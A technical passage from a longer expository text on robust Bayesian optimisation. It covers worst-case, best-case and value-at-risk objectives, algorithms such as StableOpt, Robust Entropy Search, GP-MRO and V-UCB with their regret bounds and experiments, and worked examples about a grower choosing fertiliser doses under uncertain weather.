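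$$T \ge \frac{C\,\beta_T\,\gamma_T}{\eta^2}, \qquad C = \frac{8}{\log(1+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^{-2})}.$$

The theorem assumes $f$ is a fixed function with norm at most $B$, so $\beta$ grows with the information gain, as it does in the bounding-box method. With $B = 1$, a noise variance of 0.25, an information gain of 10 and $\xi = 0.1$, it takes about 2,500 tests to guarantee a regret of 0.5, which is half the prior standard deviation of $f$.

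For the squared exponential kernel in $p$ dimensions, the bound on $T$ grows like $\eta^{-2}(\log\frac{1}{\eta})^{2p}$, apart from smaller logarithmic factors. Bogunovic and colleagues also prove, for shifted designs, that every algorithm needs at least on the order of $\eta^{-2}(\log\frac{1}{\eta})^{p/2}$ tests. Their proof uses functions that are nearly flat except for one narrow valley of depth $2\eta$. Any design within $\varepsilon$ of the valley is bad, because the adversary can shift it into the valley. An algorithm that has not found the valley therefore has a substantial chance of recommending a bad design. As $\eta$ shrinks, the valley becomes shallower, which makes it harder to detect through the noise, and narrower, which means it could be in more places.

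They describe the two rates as nearly matching. Both have the same main factor, $\eta^{-2}$, but their logarithmic factors differ, which matters in several dimensions. With $p = 4$, reducing $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the upper rate by 25,600 and the lower one by 400. The gap is wider for the Matérn kernel, as it is in ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

### The experiments

The clearest of the four experiments uses a polynomial with two design variables, where an adversary can shift the chosen point by a distance of up to 0.5. The polynomial's ordinary maximum is 20.82, but the worst shift from that point reduces the payoff to −22.34. The highest worst-case payoff available is −4.33, at a point far from the ordinary maximum. Bogunovic and colleagues ran each method 100 times, with 10 random starting tests and 100 rounds. StableOpt did much better than all four alternatives, which in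 later rounds recommended points close to the ordinary maximum.

The polynomial also shows how much a designer can lose by guarding against the worst case. With no shift, the objective value at the robust optimum is only about 0.8, which is 20 units lower than at the ordinary optimum. Under the worst shift, it is 18 units higher.

Another experiment isolates the effect of step 3. The aim was to recommend a group of films that the user would like in full, so each group's score was the user's rating of its least-liked film. The data covered 1,682 films, sorted into 80 groups, and the results are averages over 500 users. One alternative chose groups as StableOpt does, but then asked the user to rate the film with the lowest upper bound instead of the lowest lower bound. StableOpt found the best group, but neither this alternative nor GP-UCB did.

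In a robot-pushing task, one set of three inputs had to work for two possible target locations. Over 30 random pairs of targets, StableOpt did best except in some of the earliest rounds. The last experiment used chlorophyll measurements from Lake Zürich to look for a rectangular region with a high concentration throughout. An alternative that chose its test points by the GP-UCB rule, but recommended designs as StableOpt does, had the lowest regret early on. In the later rounds, only StableOpt recommended a nearly optimal region.

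Bogunovic and colleagues set $\sqrt{\beta} = 2$ in all of these experiments because the value from the theorem was too conservative, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the version of the algorithm they tested.

### A search inside a search

StableOpt needs few tests but can need a lot of computation. In step 2, the program minimises $u(x, w)$ over $w$ for every design it considers. With a finite list of environments, it can check each one. With continuous weather, it has to run a second optimisation inside the first, and $u$ usually has several local minima in $w$. If the outer search considers 1,000 designs and each inner search takes 1,000 evaluations of the model, choosing a single test takes a million evaluations.

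*Robust Entropy Search for Safe Efficient Bayesian Optimization* (Weichert, Kister and colleagues, 2024) reports that GP-UCB took a median of 0.15 seconds to choose a test and StableOpt took 45 seconds on a problem with one continuous design variable and one continuous environmental variable. On a grid of 2,500 designs and 11 environments, both took 0.026 seconds.

A faster inner search may stop at a local minimum and overestimate a design's worst-case payoff, making a fragile design look safe. An outer search that misses the best design only loses some payoff. Kudva and Paulson note that the two-level problem is tractable when the designer knows the full formula for $f$ and it satisfies certain convexity and concavity conditions. A black-box simulator provides neither the formula nor a guarantee of those conditions. Bogunovic and colleagues suggest an approximate local search for continuous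 problems. A cautious grower could check the recommended dose with a much more thorough search over $w$, which is practical because it involves only one dose.

### A growing list of bad environments

An older approach, relaxation, replaces $\Omega$ with a short list of difficult environments and extends the list when necessary:

1. Start the list with one environment, chosen at random.
2. Find the design with the best worst case over the list.
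3. Search all of $\Omega$ for the environment where that design does worst.
4. Add that environment to the list and return to step 2, until the worst case stops changing.

For designs A to D from the earlier table, suppose the list of environments starts with only $w_5$, where D has the highest payoff, 15. D's lowest payoff is 0, in $w_1$ and $w_2$, so the search can return either. If it returns $w_2$, the best design over $w_2$ and $w_5$ is B, which earns at least 6. The search then finds that B loses 10 in $w_1$, and once $w_1$ is on the list, the best design is A. A's lowest payoff over all five environments is 5, the same as over the list, so the method stops without adding $w_3$ or $w_4$.

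This stopping point is correct because leaving out environments never lowers a design's minimum, so the best score over the list is at least as high as the best worst case over $\Omega$. A design whose minimum over all of $\Omega$ equals that score is therefore optimal.

In the black-box version, each of the two searches is a Bayesian optimisation with its own tests. Wabersich and Toussaint's *Automatic Testing and MiniMax Optimization of System Parameters for Best Worst-Case Performance* compares this with full nesting, which runs a complete search for the worst environment at every design it considers. On a noise-free toy problem the two performed almost identically, with 640 evaluations for relaxation and 606 for nesting. The paper's formulas give a larger difference when each search needs many tests. If each search takes up to 50, nesting takes up to 2,500 in total, while relaxation takes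 750 for five rounds and about 2,100 for ten. Relaxation therefore saves the most when a few environments cause all the bad results.

Relaxation handles noise poorly because it takes the minimum of several noisy results, which tends to be too low. Wabersich and Toussaint also point out that the errors propagate, because a poor choice of design leads to a poor choice of environment for the list.

*A new expected-improvement algorithm for continuous minimax optimization* (Marzat, Walter and Piet-Lahanier, 2016) reduced the number of evaluations by adapting expected improvement to the max-min problem. StableOpt shares data more widely by fitting one model to all pairs $(x, w)$, and it can move on to another dose without first finishing a search for the worst weather.

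### Robust Entropy Search

StableOpt tests pairs that might reveal the worst case of a promising design. Robust Entropy Search, the method that Weichert and colleagues propose, instead tests the pair whose result should give the most information about the solution. They minimise costs, so the steps here are in terms of payoffs:

1. Draw a random function from the Gaussian process.
2. Find the worst environment and worst payoff of each design under that function, and the best worst case overall.
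3. Condition the model on these answers. No payoff of a design may fall below its sampled worst payoff, and its payoff in the sampled worst environment may not exceed the best worst case.
4. Compare the model's variance at each pair before and after this conditioning, and test the pair where the variance falls by the largest factor.

If conditioning on the answer greatly reduces the variance at a pair, the result there must be closely related to the answer. The method can average over several random functions, but Weichert and colleagues found that one was enough.

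Over at least 50 runs on each of several artificial problems, Robust Entropy Search had lower median regret than StableOpt on nearly all of them. StableOpt often had lower regret in its luckier runs. It sometimes settled early on one local optimum, which worked well if that was the best one. Unlike Robust Entropy Search, StableOpt also needs a value of $\beta$.

Some of the difference between Robust Entropy Search and StableOpt may come from where Weichert and colleagues measured regret. For Robust Entropy Search, they measured it at the design with the best worst case under the posterior mean. For StableOpt, they measured it at the design the algorithm was about to test, although Bogunovic and colleagues recommend the design with the highest lower bound.

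Robust Entropy Search has no regret bound, and it is slow, taking a median of 233 seconds to choose a test on the continuous problem and 199 seconds on the grid. This delay matters less when each test takes a long time. Weichert and colleagues also applied the method to a simulation of pressing sheet metal into shape, where one run takes 12 minutes. If choosing a test there took 233 seconds, compared with 45 for StableOpt, each round would take about 25% longer, so Robust Entropy Search would save time if it needed at least 20% fewer tests. If a test took one second, StableOpt would be much faster overall.

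### Using known structure

BONSAI (Kudva and Paulson, 2025) is a method for simulators made up of several connected parts. A chemical plant's profit, for example, may depend on a flow simulation, a process simulation and a formula for costs. BONSAI fits a separate Gaussian process to each unknown part, uses the known formulas exactly, and combines them according to how the parts are connected. It chooses tests with a form of Thompson sampling, which optimises functions drawn at random from the model.

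Kudva and Paulson report finding better designs with fewer tests than existing worst-case methods, on artificial and engineering problems. The gain depends on observing the output of each part, which is usually possible in a simulator but rarely in a field trial. Their regret bounds cover only a special case without environmental uncertainty. For an ordinary black box, Inatsu's randomised algorithm, also from 2025, has a regret bound for the worst case.

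### How much depends on Omega

All of these methods take $\Omega$ as given, but the choice of $\Omega$ can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Here are the lowest payoffs of designs A to D after leaving out the driest weather, $w_1$, which has a probability of 5%, and then $w_2$ as well, which has a probability of 15%:

| | All five environments | Without $w_1$ | Without $w_1$ and $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
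| A | **5** | 5 | 5 |
| B | −10 | **6** | 6 |
| C | 3 | 3 | **8** |
| D | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Leaving out one environment changes the worst-case choice from A to B, and leaving out two changes it to C. The expectation is much less sensitive. Without $w_1$, and with the other probabilities rescaled to sum to 1, C still ranks first, with an expected value of 7.2 against 6.5 for B.

The worst case ignores the probabilities of the environments in $\Omega$, but a designer can hardly choose those environments without thinking about probability. Leaving out $w_1$ as too unlikely sets a threshold somewhere above 5%. In this table, that is equivalent to choosing a level for VaR. The three columns are exactly the VaR scores at levels up to 0.05, from 0.05 to 0.20, and from 0.20 to 0.50, because all four designs do worst in the same weather.

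Adding environments to $\Omega$ can never raise a design's worst-case score. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) states this for perturbations of limited size: as the limit grows, the worst-case utility of every decision falls or stays the same. It falls faster for some designs than for others. Suppose an error of size $e$ in a fertiliser spreader reduces the yield of a sensitive dose to $8 - 2e$ and that of a stable dose to $6 - 0.5e$. If the error is at most 1, the sensitive dose has the better worst case, 6 against 5.5. If the error can reach 2, the stable dose does, 5 against 4.

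### Drawing the set

Physical limits are the best basis for $\Omega$ where they exist. A manufacturer may reject any part outside its tolerance, and a valve cannot open more than fully. Weather has no such limits, and past records can miss future extremes. With 20 years of independent records from an unchanging climate, there is a 9.5% chance that next year's rainfall will be higher or lower than in all of those years. With several weather variables, the chance that at least one will be outside its recorded range is higher.

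A designer might instead choose a set that contains the weather with a probability of, say, 90%. The shape of the set then matters a great deal. Suppose the payoff is the sum of three independent weather factors, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Here are the worst cases over two sets that both have a probability of 90%, with VaR for comparison:

| | Score |
|---|---|
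| Worst case over a box (each factor between −2.11 and 2.11) | −6.3 |
| Worst case over a ball (radius 2.50) | −4.3 |
| VaR at 0.1 | −2.2 |

The box is the easiest set to define because it needs only a range for each variable. But its score is determined by the corner where all three factors are at their lowest at once, which almost never happens. A designer who wants 90% protection and uses a box is therefore far more cautious than intended, and the excess grows with the number of variables. The ball gives a higher score because it cuts off the corners. VaR is higher still because it disregards only the worst 10% of payoffs, whereas the 10% that the ball excludes also contains some very favourable weather. If the factors tend to be low together, as temperature and sunlight often are, the all-low corner is more likely and the set should extend further in that direction.

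A designer who knows the probabilities only roughly can take the worst case over a set of distributions, called an ambiguity set, instead of over a set of environments.

The grower can also check how the best design changes with $\Omega$ without running new trials, because the model of $f(x, w)$ is valid for any $\Omega$ that the tests cover reasonably well. If the same dose is best for every plausible set, the exact boundary of $\Omega$ doesn't matter. Otherwise, the grower at least knows which kind of weather to consider more carefully.

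Another option, used by Kinnunen and colleagues, is to fix an acceptable payoff and look for the design that tolerates the largest perturbation without falling below it. This avoids having to assume a maximum perturbation in advance. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) has a similar aim, but for problems where an adversary also perturbs the inputs during testing. In the spreader example, a grower who needs a yield of 5 is better off with the stable dose, which tolerates an error of 2, than with the sensitive dose, which tolerates 1.5. If the grower needs 5.5, the sensitive dose is better, because it tolerates an error of 1.25 and the stable dose only 1. The grower still has to choose a required yield, but many growers know their break-even yield better than they know how inaccurate a spreader can be.

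### Tossing a coin

Sometimes the worst case looks bleak only because the designer has to commit to one design. Consider two designs and two environments:

| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Design 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Design 2 | 0 | 1 |

Each design guarantees a payoff of only 0. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them guarantees an expected payoff of 0.5 in both $w_1$ and $w_2$.

Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues (2020), in *Mixed Strategies for Robust Optimization of Unknown Objectives*, give an algorithm, GP-MRO, that finds such lotteries when $f$ is unknown and there are finitely many environments:

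1. Give every environment the same weight.
2. Choose the design with the highest weighted average of upper bounds.
3. Test it in the environment where the model is most uncertain.
4. Shift weight towards the environments where the designs chosen so far have low upper bounds, and return to step 2.

The result is a random choice among the designs from all rounds, with each round equally likely. In the two-by-two game, choosing design 1 shifts weight to $w_2$, which makes design 2 the better choice, and over many rounds each design is chosen about half the time. For the squared exponential kernel, the number of tests needed is similar to StableOpt's, with extra terms that grow slowly with the number of environments. The target is at least as high as StableOpt's, because always using one design is a special case of choosing at random.

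Sessa and colleagues tested the idea in a driving simulation. A self-driving car at 20 metres per second approaches a slower car, whose human driver may steer in either direction. The fixed plan with the best worst case is to brake and stay behind, because the other driver could block whichever side the car was certain to take. In 1,000 simulations of 10 seconds each, the car never overtook under the fixed plan. Under the randomised plan, it overtook 408 times and travelled 169 metres on average instead of 123.

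Randomising works only if whoever sets the environment can't see the result in time to react. An opponent who sees the coin land can always pick the environment in which the chosen design earns 0. The other driver might notice the car starting to pull out to the left, so the advantage depends on how quickly that driver can respond. The grower's coin toss meets the condition because the weather doesn't react to it.

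The guarantee also applies only to the expected payoff. In any single season, the coin toss leaves a 50% chance of earning 0, so randomising suits a designer who draws a new design many times and cares about the total. A manufacturer that has to certify one design can't randomise.

The grower may do better by planting half the field with each design. If the yields simply add up, this earns 0.5 in both kinds of weather.

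Neither approach helps with designs A to D. No design earns more than 5 in $w_1$, so no lottery or split can guarantee more than the 5 that A already guarantees. Mixing improves the guarantee only when, in every environment, at least one design earns more than the best fixed design's worst case. Mixing never improves the expectation when the probabilities are known, because a lottery's expected payoff is an average of the designs' expected payoffs and can't exceed the highest of them.

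## What does the best case measure, and when is it a sensible objective?

The best case is a design's highest payoff over all environments. Maximising it is the simplest of the four problems to solve, but the solution is useful to few designers.

### One search instead of two

The designer chooses $x$ to maximise a quantity that is itself a maximum over $w$, so the two searches merge into one:

$$\max_{x}\,\max_{w \in \Omega} f(x,w) = \max_{(x,w)} f(x,w).$$

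A design's best case is its highest payoff over all possible weather, so the highest best case over all designs $x$ equals the highest payoff over all pairs $(x, w)$. The grower can therefore treat the weather as an extra input, run ordinary Bayesian optimisation over pairs, and keep the dose from the best pair.

The regret guarantees carry over as well. A design's best case is at least as high as its payoff in any environment, so $F(x_t) \ge f(x_t, w_t)$ and

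$$F(x^*) - F(x_t) \le \max_{(x,w)} f(x,w) - f(x_t, w_t).$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary regret of the pair. Any regret bound for ordinary Bayesian optimisation therefore also bounds the best-case regret, including Iwazaki's tighter bound for GP-UCB. This argument fails for the other three objectives, because a tested payoff can be higher than a design's worst case, average or quantile.

For the best case, the designer needs no probabilities for $w$ and no nested search, and can use any standard acquisition function. The search space still includes $w$, so a grower with one dose and three weather variables has to search four dimensions. Prior knowledge can sometimes reduce this number. For example, if the grower knows that yield always rises with light, they can fix light at its maximum.

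A high best case is also easy to confirm. One noise-free test that returns 15 proves that the design's best case is at least 15. To confirm that its worst case is at least 5, the designer would have to test every environment or rely on the model.

### Optimism about f and optimism about w

Every upper-confidence-bound rule is optimistic about the unknown function, because it gives each design the benefit of the doubt. The best-case objective adds optimism about the environment. Here are doses P and Q from the discussion of StableOpt, with their best-case intervals:

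| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose P | 4 to 5 | 6 to 9 | 3 to 6 | 6 to 9 |
| Dose Q | 3 to 8 | 8 to 15 | 5 to 7 | 8 to 15 |

GP-UCB on pairs tests Q in $w_2$, where the upper bound is 15. Suppose repeated tests correct this optimism about $f$ by showing that the yield there is only 8. Q's best case is then 8, P's might be as high as 9, and the algorithm moves on to P.

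Now suppose the tests confirm a yield of 15. Q then has the highest best case, even if $w_2$ occurs once in a hundred seasons and Q yields 3 in $w_1$. More tests can't change this, because the optimism about $w$ comes from the choice of objective and would remain even if the grower knew $f$ exactly.

StableOpt combines optimism about $f$ with pessimism about $w$, so using an upper-confidence-bound rule does not commit a designer to hoping for good weather.

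### When someone will choose w

The best case is the right objective when someone will set $w$ after the design is fixed, wants the same payoff as the designer, and can find the best setting. A grower whose greenhouse can reproduce $w_5$ every season should plant design D from the earlier table, which would earn 15.

The payoff has to include the cost of setting $w$. If keeping the greenhouse at $w_5$ costs 8 a season more than any other condition, D earns 7 after that cost and C earns 8, so C is better. Control does not have to be perfect. If the greenhouse falls back to $w_3$ whenever it fails to reach $w_5$, D still has a higher average than C as long as the greenhouse reaches $w_5$ in at least 47% of seasons.

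The best case is a sensible objective in robot design because engineers can retune a controller after building the body. *Neural Approaches to Co-Optimization in Robotics* (2022) describes evaluating each candidate body by solving for its optimal controller, which amounts to scoring the body by its best case. To avoid optimising a controller from scratch for every body, one of its methods trains a single controller that takes the design as an input.

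*Data-efficient Learning of Morphology and Controller for a Microrobot* (2019) studies a robot whose body cannot be altered once made, so each change means fabricating and assembling a new one. Its method uses Bayesian optimisation to pick several promising bodies to print together on one silicon wafer, and reuses past evaluations when it tunes their controllers. The paper reports a significant improvement over standard Bayesian optimisation. Searching over bodies and controllers together gives the right answer in such a problem, but ignores that a new body costs far more than a new controller setting.

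A grower who has a perfect forecast but cannot choose the weather would plant the best design for each season and average 8.95, well below the best case of 15. Waiting for good weather also usually earns less than the best case suggests. $w_5$ comes once in five seasons on average, so a grower who leaves the field empty until then and plants D earns only 3 a season, less than A's 5.

### When the other party has its own objective

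Often the person who sets $w$ pursues their own goal rather than trying to help or hinder whoever chooses $x$. For example, a seed company chooses a variety, and farmers then choose the sowing date that earns *them* the most. This is a bilevel problem, in which a leader picks $x$ and a follower responds with a $w$ that maximises a second function $g(x, w)$.

Sometimes several responses are equally good for the follower. If farmers are indifferent between two dates that earn the company 10 and 2, the optimistic formulation scores the variety 10 and the pessimistic one scores it 2. The best-case and worst-case objectives are special cases of the leader's problem, with $g = f$ and $g = -f$ respectively. If the follower is indifferent between all responses, the optimistic formulation is also the best case over all of $\Omega$, because it assumes that an indifferent follower chooses whatever is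 best for the leader.

Chew, Nguyen and Low (2025), in *BILBO*, maximise the leader's payoff over both $x$ and the follower's optimal responses, which is the optimistic formulation. Leaving out constraints, each round of their algorithm works as follows:

1. For each $x$, find the response with the highest upper bound on the follower's payoff.
2. Keep every response whose upper bound is at least the lower bound of that one, since it could still be optimal.
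3. Among the remaining pairs, choose the one with the highest upper bound on the leader's payoff.
4. Measure whichever function, the leader's or the follower's, could be contributing the most regret. If it is the follower's, switch to the response found in step 1 when that one is more uncertain.

Step 3 applies GP-UCB to pairs, restricted to responses the follower might choose. Chew and colleagues prove that the average regret goes to zero for common kernels. In one artificial problem with two leader variables, three follower variables and many tied responses, their method had the lowest regret after about 250 queries. A nested method did badly because it predicted only one response for each $x$. The results are averages over only five runs, and both baselines were built by Chew and colleagues. In a simulated electricity market, their method's regret fell fastest but levelled off, because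 the follower's objective had a jump that the Gaussian process could not represent.

Kanayama, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Bayesian Optimization for Bilevel Optimization Problems*, assume that the follower has a unique best response, so ties don't arise. In one of their examples, a crystal designer wants a good physical property, but the crystal must also be stable, which means minimising its energy. A best-case search could return a structure that has an excellent physical property but is unstable.

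### Screening designs and finding limits

A designer can also use the best case to rule designs out. A grower who needs a yield of 10 can discard dose P without knowing how likely any weather is, because P's highest upper bound is 9. The grower learns much less about a dose that passes this test, such as Q, which may reach 10 only in $w_2$, or not at all.

The highest best case across all designs is an upper limit on performance, and subtracting the highest expectation from it gives the value of fully controlling the environment. In the earlier table these are 15 and 7, so full control is worth 8 a season. A greenhouse that costs 10 a season can't pay for itself, however well it works. The gain also depends on the design. Control adds 10.2 to D's average, 1 to C's and nothing to A's.

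Screening needs an estimate of the best case for *every* design. An ordinary search over pairs doesn't provide this, because it concentrates on the best pair and reveals little about how well other designs could perform. *Profile Bayesian Optimization for Expensive Computer Experiments* (Kyger, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for the diffuser of a jet engine. Longer diffusers lose less energy, but shorter ones are cheaper and more practical. The engineers want to know the lowest possible energy loss at each length, after optimising five other inputs that describe the curvature and the position of a bypass. With the sign flipped, this is the best case as a function of length.

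Expected improvement works badly here because it compares each candidate with the lowest loss found at any length. A short diffuser can't match a long one, so its expected improvement is close to zero even if nobody has found a good shape for it. Profile expected improvement, which Ginsbourger and colleagues proposed in 2014, instead compares each candidate with the estimated best for its own length. Kyger and colleagues found that this still explores too little, so they first choose a length that improves coverage of the whole range, then use profile expected improvement to choose the other five inputs.

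To estimate the curve, they draw many functions from the model, find each function's lowest loss at each length, and average these minimum losses across functions. Their spread gives an interval for the best achievable loss at each length. They report that the method outperforms ordinary Bayesian optimisation and earlier profile methods on various benchmarks. A simplified simulation of the diffuser takes 10 minutes, and more accurate versions take several hours.

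### Where the best case misleads

None of these justifications applies to a grower with an open field, and design D shows the problem with ignoring probabilities. D's best-case score of 15 comes entirely from $w_5$. If the probability of $w_5$ fell from 20% to 1%, with the other probabilities rising in proportion, D's average would fall from 4.8 to 2.4, but its best case would still be 15 and it would still rank first under the best-case objective.

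The best-case score also depends on how broadly the designer defines $\Omega$. Adding environments can raise the score but never lower it. If someone adds a freak season in which B earns 20, B becomes the top design. Using a simulator creates a similar risk, because a search over $w$ may settle on conditions where the simulator overestimates the design's performance.

Noise exaggerates the result further if the designer reports the highest measurement. If 20 pairs have the same true payoff and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest measurement is on average about 0.9 too high. The model's posterior mean at the best pair is a safer estimate because it allows for noise.

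### The maximax and Hurwicz rules

The best-case rule, maximax (or maxmax), is the opposite of maximin, the worst-case rule associated with the statistician Abraham Wald. Its weakness as general advice is that it ignores every loss a design could make, as long as the design has one good outcome.

Hurwicz's rule, with weight $\lambda$ on the worst case and $1-\lambda$ on the best case, is a compromise between the two. (Some textbooks put $\lambda$ on the best case instead.) Here are the scores for the four designs:

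| Weight $\lambda$ on the worst case | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (maximax) | 5 | 7 | 8 | **15** |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0.2 | 6 | **9** |
| 0.6 | 5 | −3.2 | 5 | **6** |
| 0.8 | **5** | −6.6 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 (maximin) | **5** | −10 | 3 | 0 |

If D were unavailable, C would win for every $\lambda$ below 0.6.

A designer can find their $\lambda$ by asking what guaranteed payoff they would accept in place of a gamble with unknown odds. D's payoff ranges from 0 to 15, so its score is $15(1-\lambda)$. A grower who values D the same as a guaranteed 3 has $\lambda = 0.8$ and should choose A.

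The standard objection to Hurwicz's rule is that it ignores everything between the extremes. Suppose one design scores 1 in 99 environments and 0 in the last, while another scores 0 in those 99 and 1 in the last. Both have a worst case of 0 and a best case of 1, so the rule ranks them equally at every $\lambda$. A defender can reply that the number of environments means nothing without probabilities, since the 99 could be one kind of weather divided into 99 parts. That reply is reasonable under complete ignorance, but growers usually know something about the weather, and it is hard to see why they should ignore what they know.

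The common regret bound holds for Hurwicz's rule because the rule has both the monotonicity and the shift property. At $\lambda = 0.5$, dose Q has a worst case between 3 and 7 and a best case between 8 and 15, so its Hurwicz score is between 5.5 and 11. That interval is 5.5 wide, which is narrower than Q's widest interval for $f$, at 7.

However, the simple method no longer works if the objective puts any weight on the worst case, because that brings back the inner search over $w$. The algorithm also has to learn about both the most harmful and the most favourable weather for each design.

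### Theorems without experiments

The general theorems in Inatsu's paper and in the paper by Inatsu and colleagues include the best case, but neither paper's experiments optimise it. Inatsu tests the expectation, the chance of reaching a target, and the expectation minus a penalty for variability. Inatsu and colleagues test the expectation, the standard deviation, the worst case, and the lowest average over a set of possible distributions. In their drug example, they scored each compound by its worst isomer. They could have used the best case if chemists were able to isolate the most effective isomer of each compound.

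This gap matters less for the best case than it would for another objective. The best case reduces to ordinary maximisation, so decades of experiments with ordinary Bayesian optimisation are evidence about it. The profile and bilevel experiments are also relevant, though they have different goals.

Nobody seems to have tested whether the general algorithms work well for the best-case objective. If a dose has intervals of 1 to 8, 4 to 6 and 5 to 10 under three kinds of weather, the general algorithms test it under the first, where the model is most uncertain, while GP-UCB on pairs tests it under the third, which has the highest upper bound. GP-UCB on pairs will probably need fewer tests, and it is easier to program.

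## How is value-at-risk optimised, and what does it leave out?

A design's VaR at level 0.1 is the payoff that separates the worst tenth of its outcomes from the rest. To find it, an algorithm has to determine which side of that boundary each payoff falls on, but it doesn't need exact values for payoffs far from the boundary. Tests that help settle which side a payoff falls on are therefore much more useful than others. Because VaR is only the boundary, it doesn't depend on how far below it the worst payoffs fall.

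### V-UCB

Nguyen and colleagues call their algorithm V-UCB. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the confidence bounds $l$ and $u$ for every pair $(x, w)$.
2. For each design, compute the VaR of its upper bounds, and choose the design $x_t$ for which this is highest.
3. For that design, choose a lacing value $w_t$, which is an environment whose interval for $f$ contains the whole interval for the VaR.
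4. Test the pair $(x_t, w_t)$ and update the model.

Step 2 is the usual upper-confidence-bound rule applied to VaR. The new idea is in step 3, and a small example shows why the algorithm needs it. The example comes from the V-UCB paper, with invented numbers added. One dose faces three equally likely kinds of weather, and $\alpha$ is 0.4:

| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound $l$ | 4 | 7 | 2 |
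| Upper bound $u$ | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Each kind of weather has probability 1/3, so the total probability first reaches 0.4 at the second-lowest yield. The second-lowest lower bound is 4, from $w_1$, and the second-lowest upper bound is 7, from $w_2$. The VaR is therefore between 4 and 7.

The grower already knows the yields in $w_1$ and $w_2$ exactly, so more tests there would not narrow this interval, even though those yields set its two ends. All the uncertainty about the VaR comes from $w_3$. If the yield in $w_3$ is below 4, the VaR is 4. If it is above 7, the VaR is 7, and in between, the VaR equals the yield in $w_3$. If tests in $w_3$ narrow the interval for its yield to between 5 and 6, the interval for the VaR also shrinks to between 5 and 6. Here $w_3$ is the lacing value, because its interval of 2 to 9 contains the VaR's interval of 4 to 7. The name refers to the way tests there pull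 the two ends of the VaR's interval together, like a lace.

### Why a lacing value always exists

Let $S$ be the set of environments where $l$ is at most the VaR of $l$. By the definition of VaR, $S$ has probability at least $\alpha$. Suppose $u$ were below the VaR of $u$ everywhere in $S$, and let $m$ be the highest value of $u$ in $S$. Then $u \le m$ with probability at least $\alpha$, so the VaR of $u$ is at most $m$. This contradicts the assumption that $m$ is below the VaR of $u$. At least one environment in $S$ must therefore have an upper bound at or above the VaR of $u$, and this environment is a lacing value.

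In the example, $S$ contains $w_1$ and $w_3$, and only $w_3$ has an upper bound of at least 7. The argument also works for continuous weather if the bounds are continuous and $\Omega$ is closed and bounded, because $u$ then has a maximum on $S$.

The regret bound follows in one line. If all the intervals are correct, the regret of $x_t$ is at most the width of its VaR interval, and the interval at the lacing value is at least as wide:

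$$r_t \le \text{VaR}_\alpha[u] - \text{VaR}_\alpha[l] \le u(x_t, w_t) - l(x_t, w_t) = 2\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x_t, w_t).$$

As with GP-UCB, the total regret is then at most $\sqrt{C\,T\,\beta_T\,\gamma_T}$. This was the first guarantee that the average regret for VaR goes to zero. Inatsu's randomised algorithm later removed the growing factor $\beta_T$ from the bound on expected regret.

### Choosing among lacing values

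The guarantee holds for any lacing value, but some are nearly useless. Consider again the dose used earlier to show how bounds on $f$ become bounds on $F$:

| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Interval for $f$ | 1 to 8 | 4 to 6 | 5 to 10 |

At $\alpha = 0.1$, the VaR is between 4 and 6. Both $w_1$ and $w_2$ are lacing values, since their intervals contain that range. But $w_1$ is too unlikely for its yield to affect the VaR at this level. If the algorithm keeps testing in $w_1$, the interval for $w_1$ eventually becomes too narrow to contain 4 to 6, and $w_1$ stops being a lacing value. The algorithm then moves to $w_2$. The guarantee still holds, but the grower learns almost nothing about the VaR from the tests in $w_1$.

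Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend the lacing value with the highest probability, which here is $w_2$. They reason that if a single environment has probability at least $\alpha$, the VaR can't be higher than the payoff in that environment. A test there gives an upper limit on the VaR, whereas a test in an environment with probability 0.01 gives no such limit.

### What happens as alpha falls to 0

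When $\alpha$ approaches 0, the VaR of the upper bounds becomes the lowest upper bound, so step 2 becomes StableOpt's rule for choosing the design. The set $S$ shrinks to the environments with the lowest lower bound. These are all lacing values, because every environment's upper bound is at least as high as the lowest upper bound, so step 3 also becomes StableOpt's rule. With finitely many environments, the two algorithms agree once $\alpha$ is no larger than the smallest probability. For dose Q from the discussion of StableOpt, with three equally likely kinds of weather, V-UCB at $\alpha = 0.1$ would test in $w_1$, just as StableOpt does.

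### A knowledge gradient for VaR

A year before V-UCB, Cakmak and colleagues adapted the knowledge gradient to VaR and CVaR. As in the version for averages, the value of a test is the amount by which its result should improve the final choice of design. Stated for payoffs, their method, ρKG, values a candidate pair $(x, w)$ as follows:

1. Find the design with the highest expected VaR under the current model.
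2. Draw 10 possible results for the candidate test, and build an updated model for each result.
3. In each updated model, search for the design with the highest expected VaR.
4. Average the 10 highest scores and subtract the current best.

VaR lacks the simple update formula that averages have, so to score one design in step 3, the program has to draw a set of functions from the updated model, compute the VaR of each one, and average the results. It repeats this for every design it considers, in each of the 10 updated models, for every candidate pair. The method is slow because the search over designs runs inside a search over pairs.

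Two shortcuts reduce the computation. The first, ρKG^apx, considers only designs that have already been tested, instead of searching all designs in step 3. The second repeats the inner search only at every tenth step of the outer search and reuses the old answers in between, which works because a small change in the candidate pair barely moves the best designs in the updated models. Cakmak and colleagues found that the second shortcut cut computation roughly tenfold with no noticeable loss of performance.

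The program can also calculate which direction to move a design to improve it. For one sampled function, the VaR is the payoff in one environment, so its slope is the slope of that payoff. Cakmak and colleagues prove that these slope estimates converge to the true values when there is one environmental variable, but they give no regret bound.

### Comparing the running costs

Both papers give formulas for how the amount of computation grows. Suppose there have been 50 tests so far, there are 40 environments, and ρKG draws 40 functions per updated model. Suppose also that its inner search scores 300 designs, for example 20 from each of 15 starting points. Ignoring constant factors, the formulas give these costs for one step of the outer search, without the tenfold saving from reusing old answers:

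| Method | Designs scored per step | Cost relative to V-UCB |
|---|---|---|
| V-UCB | 1 | 1 |
| ρKG^apx | 500 | 1,500 |
| ρKG | 3,000 | 9,000 |

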